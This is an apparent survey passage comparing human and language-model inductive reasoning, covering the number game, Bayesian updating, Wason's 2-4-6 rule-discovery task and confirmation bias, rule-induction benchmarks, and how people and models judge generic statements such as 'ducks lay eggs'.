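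The researchers also showed the models two solved examples with the reasoning written out. This helped GPT-4o about as much as the lists did, but often helped the other models less, especially with numbers. The researchers concluded that models can narrow a rule if something prompts them to consider the possible rules, but don't do so unprompted.

That explanation fits GPT-4o well, since it could already identify the properties but used them only when they were listed in the prompt. There are still two reasons to be careful about calling the result human-like. First, the model was given lists of properties, and the people in the study were not. Second, a model could use the lists without being sensitive to suspicious coincidences, just by checking whether the new number has the properties that the examples share. A reader who notices that 93, 43, 83 and 53 all end in 3 can reject 41 without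 thinking about how likely those four numbers would be if the rule were "odd".

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by keeping the same lists of numbers but changing how the numbers were chosen. Suppose a person thought of 2, 16 and 4, and the program confirmed that its rule allowed each of them. This is weak sampling, so the examples no longer favor "powers of 2" over "even numbers", and a player should be more willing to accept 12 than if the program had picked the numbers. A model that only looks for shared properties would answer the same way in both cases.

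### A model that needed more examples

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found almost the opposite problem in o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They used the same human answers and asked the model about every number up to 100, ten times for each of 255 sets of examples. After a single example, such as 43, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a rule with the example.

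With more examples, o1-mini became more like people. Given 70 and 15, both people and the model recognized multiples of 5. Given 10 and 3, which are close together, people still accepted nearby numbers, but less readily as the distance grew. The model showed no such gradual decline. Bazigaran and Sohn concluded that it relied more on mathematical rules than people did and needed more examples before it would generalize.

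To study the difference, they used a Bayesian model that includes mathematical rules and ranges of numbers, such as 20 to 30. They measured how far its predictions were from people's answers and from o1-mini's, on a scale where 0 means identical. They also tried versions of the Bayesian model with parts removed.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
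| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Considers only the explanation that makes the examples most likely | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version predicted o1-mini best, and it can explain the model's behavior after one example. The possible ranges include one that contains only 43. A program limited to that range prints 43 every time, so no other explanation makes the example more likely. A player who considers only how likely each explanation makes the example will therefore accept only 43. After 70 and 15, "multiples of 5" makes the examples most likely, because it allows only 20 numbers, while the range from 15 to 70 allows 56.

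People probably don't reason this way because it seems odd to write a program that can only print 43. They also keep several explanations in mind at once, which is why they accept some numbers with more confidence than others. By the Bayesian standard they are right to do so, and o1-mini gives too little weight to how plausible an explanation was beforehand. But the fit doesn't show that the model calculates anything like this, because a model that simply tended not to go beyond the number it was given would produce the same answers after one example.

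Removing the size principle made the Bayesian model noticeably worse at predicting o1-mini's answers and slightly better at predicting people's. So o1-mini seems to have followed the principle more strictly than people, who also gave it only partial weight in the experiment with the bears and the lions. People relied on rules only somewhat less than o1-mini did. In the Bayesian model that fitted each best, mathematical rules had 90% of the starting probability for people and all of it for o1-mini.

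Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3. All three generalized less well than o1-mini and showed less orderly patterns, so the results for o1-mini don't describe language models in general.

### Is 41 next?

Wu and colleagues include the number game in a large comparison of people and much newer models. In one example, the program has printed 15, 39 and 35, and only 18% of the people who answered thought it would also print 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

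It isn't obvious who was right. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, and there are 50 odd numbers. If the program picks at random, three examples favor that range over "odd" by 2³, or 8 to 1. But there are thousands of possible ranges, so a player might think it unlikely from the start that the program uses exactly this one. Many slightly wider ranges would also include 41. A sensible player would be unsure, and the models' mistake may have been to show no uncertainty.

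The 18% is only 2 of 11 people. Wu and colleagues also picked this example because the models and people disagreed strongly, and they call such cases illustrative, not representative. The example shows that frontier models can still settle on a mathematical rule where people see other possibilities, but not how often this happens.

### Do these results conflict?

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models accepted too many numbers, while Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini accepted too few after one example. These results are compatible because they mostly come from different models. Both teams found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B generalized poorly when asked ordinary questions.

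The example with 41 fits as well, although it looks like another failure to narrow the rule. "Odd" is the only one of Padmanabhan and colleagues' 33 rules that fits 15, 39 and 35, so they would have left this set out of their analysis. The newer models chose the narrowest rule on the list that fit. The disagreement with people came from ranges of numbers, which the list didn't include, so the method that showed GPT-4o matching people so closely wasn't designed to detect this difference.

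In these results, some language models don't narrow a rule enough, while others pick one rule or number and stick to it, differing from people mainly by ignoring less tidy possibilities. All three comparisons use the same set of human answers, so they don't provide three independent measurements of how people play.

### Updating on repeated observations

In the number game, a number that breaks a rule eliminates that rule. Evidence is often less decisive, and many weak observations have to be combined. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with a four-button game. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual button.

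The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a player presses only button A. Each red result is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if A is the unusual button as if it isn't, and each green result is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely.

| Results from button A | Probability that A is the unusual button |
|---|---|
| None yet | 25% |
| Red | 38% |
| Red, red | 52% |
| Red, red, red | 66% |
| Red, red, green | 18% |

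The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and named the right button about 61% of the time. The best possible strategy succeeds about 68% of the time, and the best language models did about as well as people.

The design lets the researchers separate gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button after seeing the results of each player's presses. A player who did worse than that had drawn poor conclusions, and if the perfect reasoner also did badly, the presses hadn't provided good enough evidence.

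Long reasoning improved the models' conclusions more than their choices of button. For the eight models that played both with and without it, long reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points and losses from poor button choices by an average of 3.0. Several of these models drew conclusions at least as well as people when they reasoned at length, but all the models chose less informative buttons than people did.

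Models that reasoned at length also gained more from additional evidence. They scored an average of 40 points higher in games with 15 presses than in games with 2. The gain was about 11 points for models that wrote out a short chain of reasoning, and only about 3 for models that had to answer immediately.

This is the clearest evidence here that models can take the number of observations into account, and that whether they do depends heavily on how they answer. It may also explain the poor results in the number game, where Padmanabhan and colleagues' standard question called for an immediate yes or no. But lengthy reasoning doesn't guarantee human-like answers, as o1-mini's results show. Guiomar and colleagues also told the players exactly how often each kind of button shows red, information that nobody supplies in everyday generalization.

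Bini and colleagues tested a different kind of repeated observation by showing models 40 values from a randomly changing series and asking them to forecast the next ones. People tend to expect such a series to stay near its latest value for longer than it does. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same mistake, while larger models came closer to the correct forecasts. So more observations don't help if the forecaster gives the latest ones too much weight.

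### The missing experiments

The island study was so informative because it varied both the number of examples and how much the property is likely to differ from case to case. None of these model studies does both. Researchers could give a model the island questions with new names and with 1, 3 or 20 examples. If it reasons as the students did, its estimates for obesity should rise with the number of examples, while its estimates for conductivity should be close to 100% from the start. A model that always needs many examples before it generalizes would be too cautious about conductivity. One that applies the percentage in the sample to the whole group would be too confident about obesity after one example.

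The same questionnaire could also ask how likely it is that *every* member of the group has the property. As the tribe of 100 showed, the two answers should be very different even after 20 examples. The number game can't show whether a model makes this distinction, because each of its questions is about a single number.

The number-game studies also always presented the examples as numbers the program had printed, so they can't show whether a model's answers depend on how the examples were picked. Giving models the version in which a person proposes the numbers and the program checks them would test this directly. Researchers would need to run it with people too, because people don't always give the Bayesian answer. For example, they trusted David's evidence less even though his pencil made it better.

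## Do models discover and test rules the way people do?

In the experiments described so far, somebody else chose the examples and usually the conclusion too. Anyone trying to find out how something works also has to think of a possible rule and decide what to try next. The psychologist Peter Wason published the best-known test of this in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his test and then adapts it for models.

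Wason's participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fit. They wrote down a reason for each proposal and could announce a rule whenever they felt sure of it. If it was wrong, they could keep trying, up to a 45-minute limit.

Suppose the rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but someone suspects it is "even numbers going up by two." They try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 100, 102, 104. The experimenter says yes each time, so the person announces the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers don't fit the guess but still get a yes.

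Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 got there eventually. On average, those six proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fit it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists call this tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes confirmation bias.

### When confirming tests make sense

Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" is making two universal claims: every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, and every triple that fits the rule also fits the guess. Trying 8, 10, 12 tests only the first claim, which is true. Showing that the second is false requires a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

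In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing cases that fit the guess, or positive testing, isn't necessarily a bias, because it can also prove a guess wrong. Whether it can depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, work through the possibilities. These are the main ones, with number rules as examples:

| Guess | Real rule | Testing a triple that fits the guess | Testing a triple that doesn't |
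|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | can't refute the guess | 1, 2, 3 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | 1, 2, 3 gets a no and refutes it | can't refute the guess |
| Even numbers | Increasing numbers | 6, 4, 2 gets a no and refutes it | 1, 2, 3 gets a yes and refutes it |

Wason combined a very specific example with a very broad rule, so his participants tended to end up in the first row.

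Positive testing is often the better choice when the rule covers few cases. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 plants in a garden cause a rash, and a gardener suspects 10 plants but is right about only 5. Touching one of the suspected plants has a 50% chance of showing that the guess is wrong, while touching one of the other 990 has only about a 0.5% chance (5 in 990). In Wason's task, by contrast, about one in six random triples fits the rule of increasing order, so even a randomly chosen triple that didn't fit the guess had a fair chance of refuting it.

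The same test can also support one guess and count against another. The students mentioned earlier knew that lions had a property and chose to check goats before leopards. Finding the property in goats would support "all mammals" and contradict "only cats". The experimenter had given the students the broad conclusion to consider. Someone who has thought only of "even numbers going up by two" has no such reason to try 1, 2, 3.

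### Models and confirming tests

Jhaveri and colleagues began each game with a triple of numbers that fit the hidden rule and three other possible rules. For example, the numbers 97, 67, 37 are all prime, are all positive, never increase, and include at least one prime. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. It was told whether the triple fit the rule, but never whether the guess was right. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, and ran 80 games for each of the eleven setups.

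In all eleven, most of the triples fit the model's current guess. The share ranged from 58% to 88%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Tests that fit the guess | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 80% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 88% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 74% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 60% | 73% |

Setups that proposed more contradicting triples generally solved more games, and the same was true of Wason's participants. But the choice of tests can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B proposed more confirming triples with reasoning switched on than with it off, and still solved more games. Its two smaller versions did the same.

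Gemini's 73% isn't comparable to the 72% of people who eventually found Wason's rule, although the figures are nearly identical. The people had one rule to find and were told when they announced a wrong one. The models were tested on 16 rules, and the researchers counted a game as solved if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess.

Counting every confirming test as a sign of bias also doesn't account for Klayman and Ha's point that when a guess is broader than the hidden rule, only a confirming test can refute it. The researchers acknowledge this but follow Wason because most of their rules are broad. Some are narrow, though, such as "all cube numbers", and a player could easily start with a broader guess.

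### Two remedies

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two methods psychologists developed for people. In the first, they told the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test that. In the second, they told it to look for two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which don't. The answer to each test was then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

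In one of the paper's sample games, the hidden rule is "all even" and the first triple is 12, −36, −36. Under the ordinary instructions, the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, gets a yes each time and keeps its guess. Under the two-rule instructions, it starts with the same guess but tries 2, 4, 6, where the second and third numbers differ. That triple is also DAX, so the model switches to "all even".

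The results depended on whether the model reasoned before answering:

| | Ordinary instructions | Think of opposites | Look for two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average games solved, six setups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average games solved, five setups without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed under the "opposites" instruction. The trained models solved about as many games without the instruction as the originals had with it. Some of the benefit carried over to a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also became better at correcting its mistakes in math. When told that its answers were wrong and given up to five more attempts, it eventually solved 60% of problems from AIME 2025, a high-school competition, compared with 33% for the original model. The larger model's gain in math was small enough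 that it could be due to chance. The researchers compared the trained models with models that had no extra training, so the content of the training may not explain the whole improvement.

### Newer models and broader categories

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. In one game, the examples are a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and the rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so a player who suspects the rule is "vertebrates" won't discover the mistake by testing only other vertebrates, such as fish and frogs, but would discover it by testing three insects.

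Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. A separate copy of the same model judged whether the proposed items fit the rule, and its errors had little effect on the results. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were meant to confirm its guess. For models without a reasoning mode, 66% to 82% of tests were meant to confirm the guess, and these models solved 33% to 41% of their games. Reasoning didn't help every model, since the small GPT-5-Nano solved only 12%.

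So the best models here tested their guesses quite differently from most of Wason's participants. No people played this version, so it can't show whether people would also test more widely with familiar things instead of numbers.

Refuting a wrong guess only helps if the player can think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own guesses more often than any other model, yet it solved fewer games than GPT-5.2-Chat. When models failed, they often guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the words themselves in 92% of the games it lost.

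### Proposing a rule and applying it

An earlier study, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 was good at thinking of rules but bad at using them. In one task, the researchers gave it 14 translations from made-up words into sequences of colors, and it proposed several sets of translation rules. A computer program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 then revised the best set using a list of its errors.

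The program translated every new phrase correctly in more than 80% of the tasks when it applied the final rules, but GPT-4 did so in almost none when it applied the same rules itself. A person who has worked out a rule can usually follow it, although the researchers didn't test people on this.

GPT-4 also tended to patch a failed rule instead of looking for a new one. In a task with lists of numbers, it first proposed removing the value 2. When that failed, it proposed removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise removing 2. Such a patch can fit one more example without being any closer to the real rule.

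People and GPT-4 described some rules very differently. In one puzzle with colored squares, people wrote that an object drops and that any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris, while GPT-4 listed conditions for changing individual squares. The description in terms of falling objects is shorter and also applies to a larger grid.

### Rules with a provably correct answer

In most of these tasks, the examples don't determine the rule, so a sensible guess can still be wrong. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using simple rules for changing strings of letters. Mathematicians have proved how many examples are enough to determine such rules.

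One such rule is "change *a* to *b* if it comes right after *b*". If the rule is applied to the original string, *baa* becomes *bba*, because the last *a* originally follows another *a*. If it is applied to the string produced so far, *baa* becomes *bbb*, because the last *a* now follows a *b*. A third kind of rule works from right to left. The researchers told the models which kind to look for and how many letters mattered.

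One of the harder settings used four letters, three rules, and changes that could depend on the three preceding letters. The best of the six models, OpenAI's o3-mini, found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, depending on the kind of problem. But its complete answer reproduced all the examples in only 1 of 10 problems for two of the kinds and 3 of 10 for the third. None of the other five models did this on any problem. When models nearly found a rule but got it wrong, their version was more often too general than too specific.

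Models were less likely to find rules that fit all the examples when they were given more of them, even though the smallest set was enough to determine the answer. Repeating the same examples lowered their success much less, so prompt length explains only part of the decline. People weren't given this test and might also have struggled. For rules that depend on the original string, at least 340 examples are needed to determine the answer in that setting, and the models got twice as many.

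The most recent model in Hua and colleagues' published results is o3-mini, from early 2025. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models by asking them to find chains of up to 20 replacements, in which the order matters. Changing *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c* turns *ab* into *cc*, while the opposite order gives *bc*. Even GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 5% of the hard problems with long chains.

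Models have since improved a great deal at a different kind of rule-finding. ARC Prize, which tests the ability to work out unfamiliar rules, lists November 2026 scores for GPT-6.2 of 98.5% and 95.8% on its first two sets of puzzles, where a model has to infer from a few examples how colored grids change. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the third set, which consists of games that the player has to figure out by playing. These scores don't show how it would do on InductionBench, but they make it risky to assume that current models would fail as those of early 2025 did.

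More reasoning has not always helped either. The two reasoning models did best on InductionBench, but *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently worse than other models at inferring hidden special rules in four games.

### "All" and "some" inside a rule

A high score shows that a model often finds the right rule, but not whether it finds the rule the way a person would. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) ran four experiments comparing models and people throughout learning.

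The human data came from a 2016 study. People saw sets of up to five shapes and decided which were "wudsy", a made-up word with a hidden meaning. They learned the right answers after each set, and saw 25 sets containing about 75 shapes in total. The study used 112 rules, each giving the word a different meaning. Under 34 of them, such as "blue or small", whether a shape was wudsy depended only on the shape itself. The other 78 required concepts like "all" and "some", because the answer depended on the other shapes in the set. For example, a shape might be wudsy if it was the same color as another shape.

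In the first experiment, ten models saw the shapes as text and labelled them. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when there had been time to learn the rule.

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules that need "all" or "some" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |

In the second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state its rule. Its labels agreed with that rule about 96% of the time, which seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4 couldn't apply its own rules. The results may differ because checking whether a shape is "large or blue" takes a single step, while translating a phrase takes many steps that build on each other.

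By the end, GPT-4 had produced a rule equivalent to the true one for 15 of the 34 simpler rules. A Bayesian model that builds rules from logical concepts did this for 28. For rules that need "all" or "some", GPT-4 never produced a correct rule, while the Bayesian model did 23% of the time. GPT-4 usually listed features instead. When the rule was "same color as another object", it gave large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that aren't green. That rule fit only 39% of the labels it had seen.

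This doesn't prove that GPT-4 lacks the concepts of "all" and "some". Few people would expect the meaning of a word for a shape to depend on neighboring shapes, so the task may discourage such rules. People too might learn by stringing features together, but their descriptions in the 2016 study were too vague to tell.

### The right rule by a different route

In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on people's answers, including their mistakes. This made the comparison with the Bayesian model fairer, because that model had also been adjusted to fit human data. For each object in a new set of lists, they then compared the probability Gemma gave to "wudsy" with the proportion of people who had chosen it.

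The trained model accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers and followed their learning curves more closely than the Bayesian model did. Its accuracy often fell at the same objects as people's, presumably because those objects contradicted a rule that had seemed right until then. The Bayesian model learned more of the rules, but often in a less human way.

The researchers also trained a copy of Gemma on the correct labels instead of people's answers. It became more accurate than the copy trained on people's answers, but accounted for only 58% of the variation in those answers. Learning the right rules therefore made the model somewhat more human-like, but learning them the way people do required training on human answers. An ordinary chat model has no such training on this task, and an earlier study found that GPT-4 accounted for only about 42% of the variation.

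In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested whether Gemma had merely learned how people respond to particular rules. They left 20 of the 112 rules out of the training, and Gemma matched people on those 20 about as well as a copy trained on all 112. But the 20 rules combined the same concepts as the others. Two new rules depended on whether a shape had the majority or the minority color, a concept that none of the 112 involved, and the training made almost no difference on these.

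Gemma also matched people more closely on some of the rules it had trained on than on others. People and the Bayesian model eventually learned the rule "same color as another object", but Gemma stayed close to chance throughout.

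## How do people and models treat statements such as "birds fly"?

Unlike the hidden rules in those games, most everyday generalizations have exceptions. People often express them as generics, such as "birds fly", which don't specify how many birds fly. For *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 3 million generics from websites and academic papers. These averaged about 17 words, while textbook examples usually have fewer than five. Apart from function words like "the", the most common word in them was "people".

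People readily accept "lions have manes" but not "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes, since only mature males have them. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, in *Do ducks lay eggs?* (2007), explain why no ordinary quantifier captures the meaning of such statements. "All" is too strong, because people accept "tigers are striped" despite the existence of albino tigers. "Most" is also too strong, because fewer than half of lions have manes. "Some" is too weak, because it would make "birds are female" acceptable. "All normal lions" fails too, because lionesses are normal lions and have no manes.

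Sarah-Jane Leslie, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, proposes that people accept a generic statement if the property is characteristic of the kind, meaning roughly that it comes from the kind's nature. If the property isn't characteristic but is striking, such as carrying a deadly virus, people accept the statement even if only a few members have the property. Otherwise, they accept it only if most members do.

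Other researchers explain the difference statistically. *Generics and Alternatives* (2020) proposes scoring a statement by the proportion of the kind that has the property, minus the proportion among alternative kinds. With invented figures, if 40% of lions and 1% of other animals have manes, "lions have manes" scores 39 points. Half of lions and half of other animals are male, so "lions are male" scores zero. This also explains why people reject "Canadians are right-handed", since other people are right-handed about as often. But most people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", which scores less than one point because fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it.

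### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

In 2010, Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman studied how people interpret generics, using made-up animals so that nobody could already know the facts. *Generic Language For Social And Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports that people accepted generics such as "morseths have silver fur" even when relatively few of the animals, for example 10%, had the property. But people who were told only the generic took it to mean that nearly all of the animals had the property.

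Suppose an explorer finds that 30% of morseths have silver fur and reports that "morseths have silver fur". A listener then expects nearly every morseth to be silver. Both have used the sentence in the usual way, but the listener greatly overestimates how common silver fur is. Cella and colleagues note that this could help explain how unwarranted stereotypes spread, though little was known about whether the effect also occurs with social groups.

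The difference also matters for experiments that use arguments ending in "birds have property P". Someone might accept that conclusion on weak evidence and then expect the next bird to have the property, without good evidence that most birds do.

People can need even less evidence to accept a generic statement when the property it describes is dangerous. One explanation is that needlessly avoiding a harmless animal does less harm than failing to avoid a harmful one. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three experiments in which danger made generics more acceptable, but concludes that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) found an effect only when the property was neither rare nor very common.

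### "All ducks lay eggs"

People sometimes accept the universal claim too. In the 2007 experiment, 28 Princeton students accepted false statements such as "all ducks lay eggs" 46% of the time. *Do all ducks lay eggs?* (Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg, 2011) repeated the test with 56 people and more statements. For the types of statement in this table, every "all" version was false.

| Type of property | Example | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
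|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, had by all normal members | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, had by one sex | Lions have manes | 85% | 51% |
| Common but not characteristic | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Striking but rare | Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

The figure for tigers could just be loose talk, since stripeless tigers are so rare. Lionesses aren't rare, so the 51% needs another explanation.

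Leslie and colleagues think that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, while "all" takes extra effort. When asked to judge "all ducks lay eggs", people often judge the easier statement "ducks lay eggs" instead. Three-year-olds seem to do this regularly. In an earlier study, three-year-olds gave the same answers whether the experimenter asked if shoes, all shoes or some shoes have laces. They understood "all" and "some", because they correctly answered questions about small groups, such as whether all the crayons were in the box.

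This theory could also explain some of the logical mistakes discussed earlier. In one study that Leslie and colleagues cite, people thought it more likely that all ravens are black than that all young jungle ravens are black. The first can't be more likely than the second if "all" includes every raven, but the answer makes sense if people are judging "ravens are black", which could be true even if young jungle ravens were brown. People who rate robin → bird above robin → ostrich may be doing something similar.

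The simplest alternative explanation is that people don't know the facts. In another experiment, Leslie and colleagues asked 40 people about statements such as "male ducks lay eggs", either before or after the "all" statements. People accepted the false "all" statements 32% of the time when they had already answered the questions about males and females, and 50% of the time when they had not. But in 19% of cases, people correctly rejected a statement like "male ducks lay eggs" and then accepted "all ducks lay eggs".

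### Which ducks?

Perhaps these people weren't making a mistake. When someone says that everyone brought presents for Hania, "everyone" means only the guests at her party. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues argue in *Contextualising Generic and Universal Generalisations* (2019) that people likewise silently restrict "all ducks" to female ducks. According to *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025), some linguists think generics also work this way, so "birds lay eggs" is about a relevant group, such as mature female birds.

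The result about male ducks is consistent with this objection. Someone who takes "all ducks" to mean all female ducks should reject "male ducks lay eggs" and accept "all ducks lay eggs". The experiment rules out ignorance as the whole explanation, but people may still be silently restricting "all ducks" to females.

In one of two other tests for restriction, Leslie and colleagues told people that there were 431 million ducks in the world before asking about "all ducks". Acceptance of such statements fell to 30%, so the researchers concede that restriction may explain part of the effect, although the numbers may also just have made people think harder. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues reply that giving a population figure may not stop people from restricting "all".

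Second, they asked 16 people to rephrase the statements. Only 1.6% of the paraphrases mentioned a smaller group, such as female ducks, and people who produced such paraphrases weren't more likely to make the error. People turned "all" statements into generics 36% of the time. In *Generic overgeneralization effect or quantifier domain restriction?*, Karczewski (2026) gave a similar task to 65 Polish-speaking students. The students also rarely mentioned a smaller group when they rephrased statements such as "all kangaroos have pouches". They either kept a strong universal word or dropped it.

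This evidence favors the default theory but doesn't settle the question. If people restrict "all" without noticing, they may leave the restriction out of their paraphrases too. Karczewski also didn't ask students whether the statements were true, and told them not to use the Polish words for "every", which gave them a reason to drop the quantifier.

The 2007 experiment offers a more direct clue, because the students also estimated what percentage of each kind had the property. Those who had accepted the "all" version put it at 97% on average. Someone who accepted "all ducks lay eggs" while thinking only of females could still have estimated that about half of all ducks lay eggs. Khemlani and colleagues suspect that these students were trying to be consistent with their earlier answers, so the estimates may not show what they believed beforehand. Researchers might avoid this problem by first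 asking people to guess how many of 100 randomly chosen ducks lay eggs, then asking about "all ducks" a week later.

### A formula for acceptability

In 2022, Soo Hyun Ryu, Wonsuk Yang and Jong Park measured how prevalence and cue validity combine. As Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, explain, people answered questions like these about 84 generics:

- **Prevalence (P):** If you came across a duck, how likely would it be to lay eggs? The scale runs from 0 to 100.
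- **Cue validity (C):** If a bird lays eggs, how likely is it to be a duck? The scale runs from −3 to +3.

A separate group rated how acceptable each generic was (A), from −3 for "definitely reject" to +3 for "definitely accept". For the 64 generics that described a feature, this formula fitted the average ratings best:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

The last term makes each factor matter less when the other is high. For example, if P is 10 and C is 2, the formula gives −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.32 − 0.20 = 0.71.

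| | C = −1 | C = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 10 | −2.47 | 0.71 | 3.18 |
| P = 90 | 1.53 | 2.31 | 0.78 |

When a property is rare, people reject the generic if the property gives little information about the kind and mildly accept it if it gives a lot. When nearly every member has the property, they accept the generic either way.

The formula also predicts that "lions have manes" is more acceptable than "lions are male." Suppose someone gives "have manes" a prevalence of 40 and a cue validity of 2, since few other animals have manes. The predicted acceptability is then 1.31. If the same person gives "are male" a prevalence of 50 and a cue validity of −3, because a male animal is very unlikely to be a lion, the predicted acceptability is −1.79.

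But prevalence and cue validity account for only 55% of the variation in people's ratings. With a prevalence of 90 and a cue validity of −3, the formula gives "Canadians are right-handed" a score of about 1, although people reject it. The formula also underestimates how acceptable people find "ducks lay eggs", because most birds that lay eggs aren't ducks. For the 20 generics about category membership, such as "dogs are mammals", acceptability depended mainly on prevalence.

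### Twelve models and the human formula

Abassy and colleagues put the same questions to twelve models. Six were small models with published weights, four were larger or commercial models that answered directly, and two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, reasoned before answering. The models rated the original 84 generics and ConGen, a set of 732 more that people had written on websites and Reddit. Nobody has collected human ratings for ConGen, so researchers can use it to test whether models follow the human formula but not whether they agree with people.

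The table gives the correlation between some of the models' ratings and people's on the 64 original generics about features.

| Model | Acceptability | Prevalence | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

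The two reasoning models matched people's prevalence estimates about as well as any other model did, but they matched people's acceptability ratings less well than the small Gemma 2 did. Their mismatch with people on generics therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from different estimates of how common the properties are.

Like people, all twelve models accepted the original statements about category membership more readily when prevalence was higher. This relationship was weaker in ConGen, which contains technical statements such as "rabbits are hind gut fermenters". The models disagreed about prevalence in ConGen, and the relationship was stronger among statements on which they agreed.

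For features, both prevalence and cue validity usually made a generic more acceptable to the models, as they do for people. In people, each also matters less when the other is high, but this pattern was harder to detect in the models. Abassy and colleagues estimated it in four ways for each model. Of the 48 estimates, 43 went in the same direction as in people, 14 of them clearly, and none clearly went the other way. The pattern was hard to detect partly because each model gave a single whole number for each question, whereas the human ratings are averages over many people. In the small models, the pattern usually became stronger when the researchers used prevalence and cue-validity ratings averaged across models.

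### Characteristic, striking or true?

Prevalence and cue validity explained at most 42% of the variation in any model's acceptability ratings of the original features, and only 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So Abassy and colleagues asked the models about other factors, starting with the two in Leslie's account.

Almost every model found a generic more acceptable if it rated the property as characteristic of the kind. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding ratings of how characteristic and how striking each property was raised the share of variation in acceptability that could be explained from 3% to 50%. How characteristic a property is also helps explain the responses to "Canadians are right-handed". Nearly all the models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians, and most of the larger ones rejected the generic.

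A model could still be using "characteristic" as another word for "common". To check, the researchers compared generics such as "ducks lay eggs" with ones such as "cars have radios". People consider the first kind of property more characteristic but slightly less common. Seven of the twelve models also rated it as more characteristic when their own prevalence estimates were held fixed, and the two reasoning models did so by the widest margins. In 2024, Zhimin Hu and colleagues found that models largely failed to make a related distinction once prevalence was held fixed, so some newer models seem to have improved.

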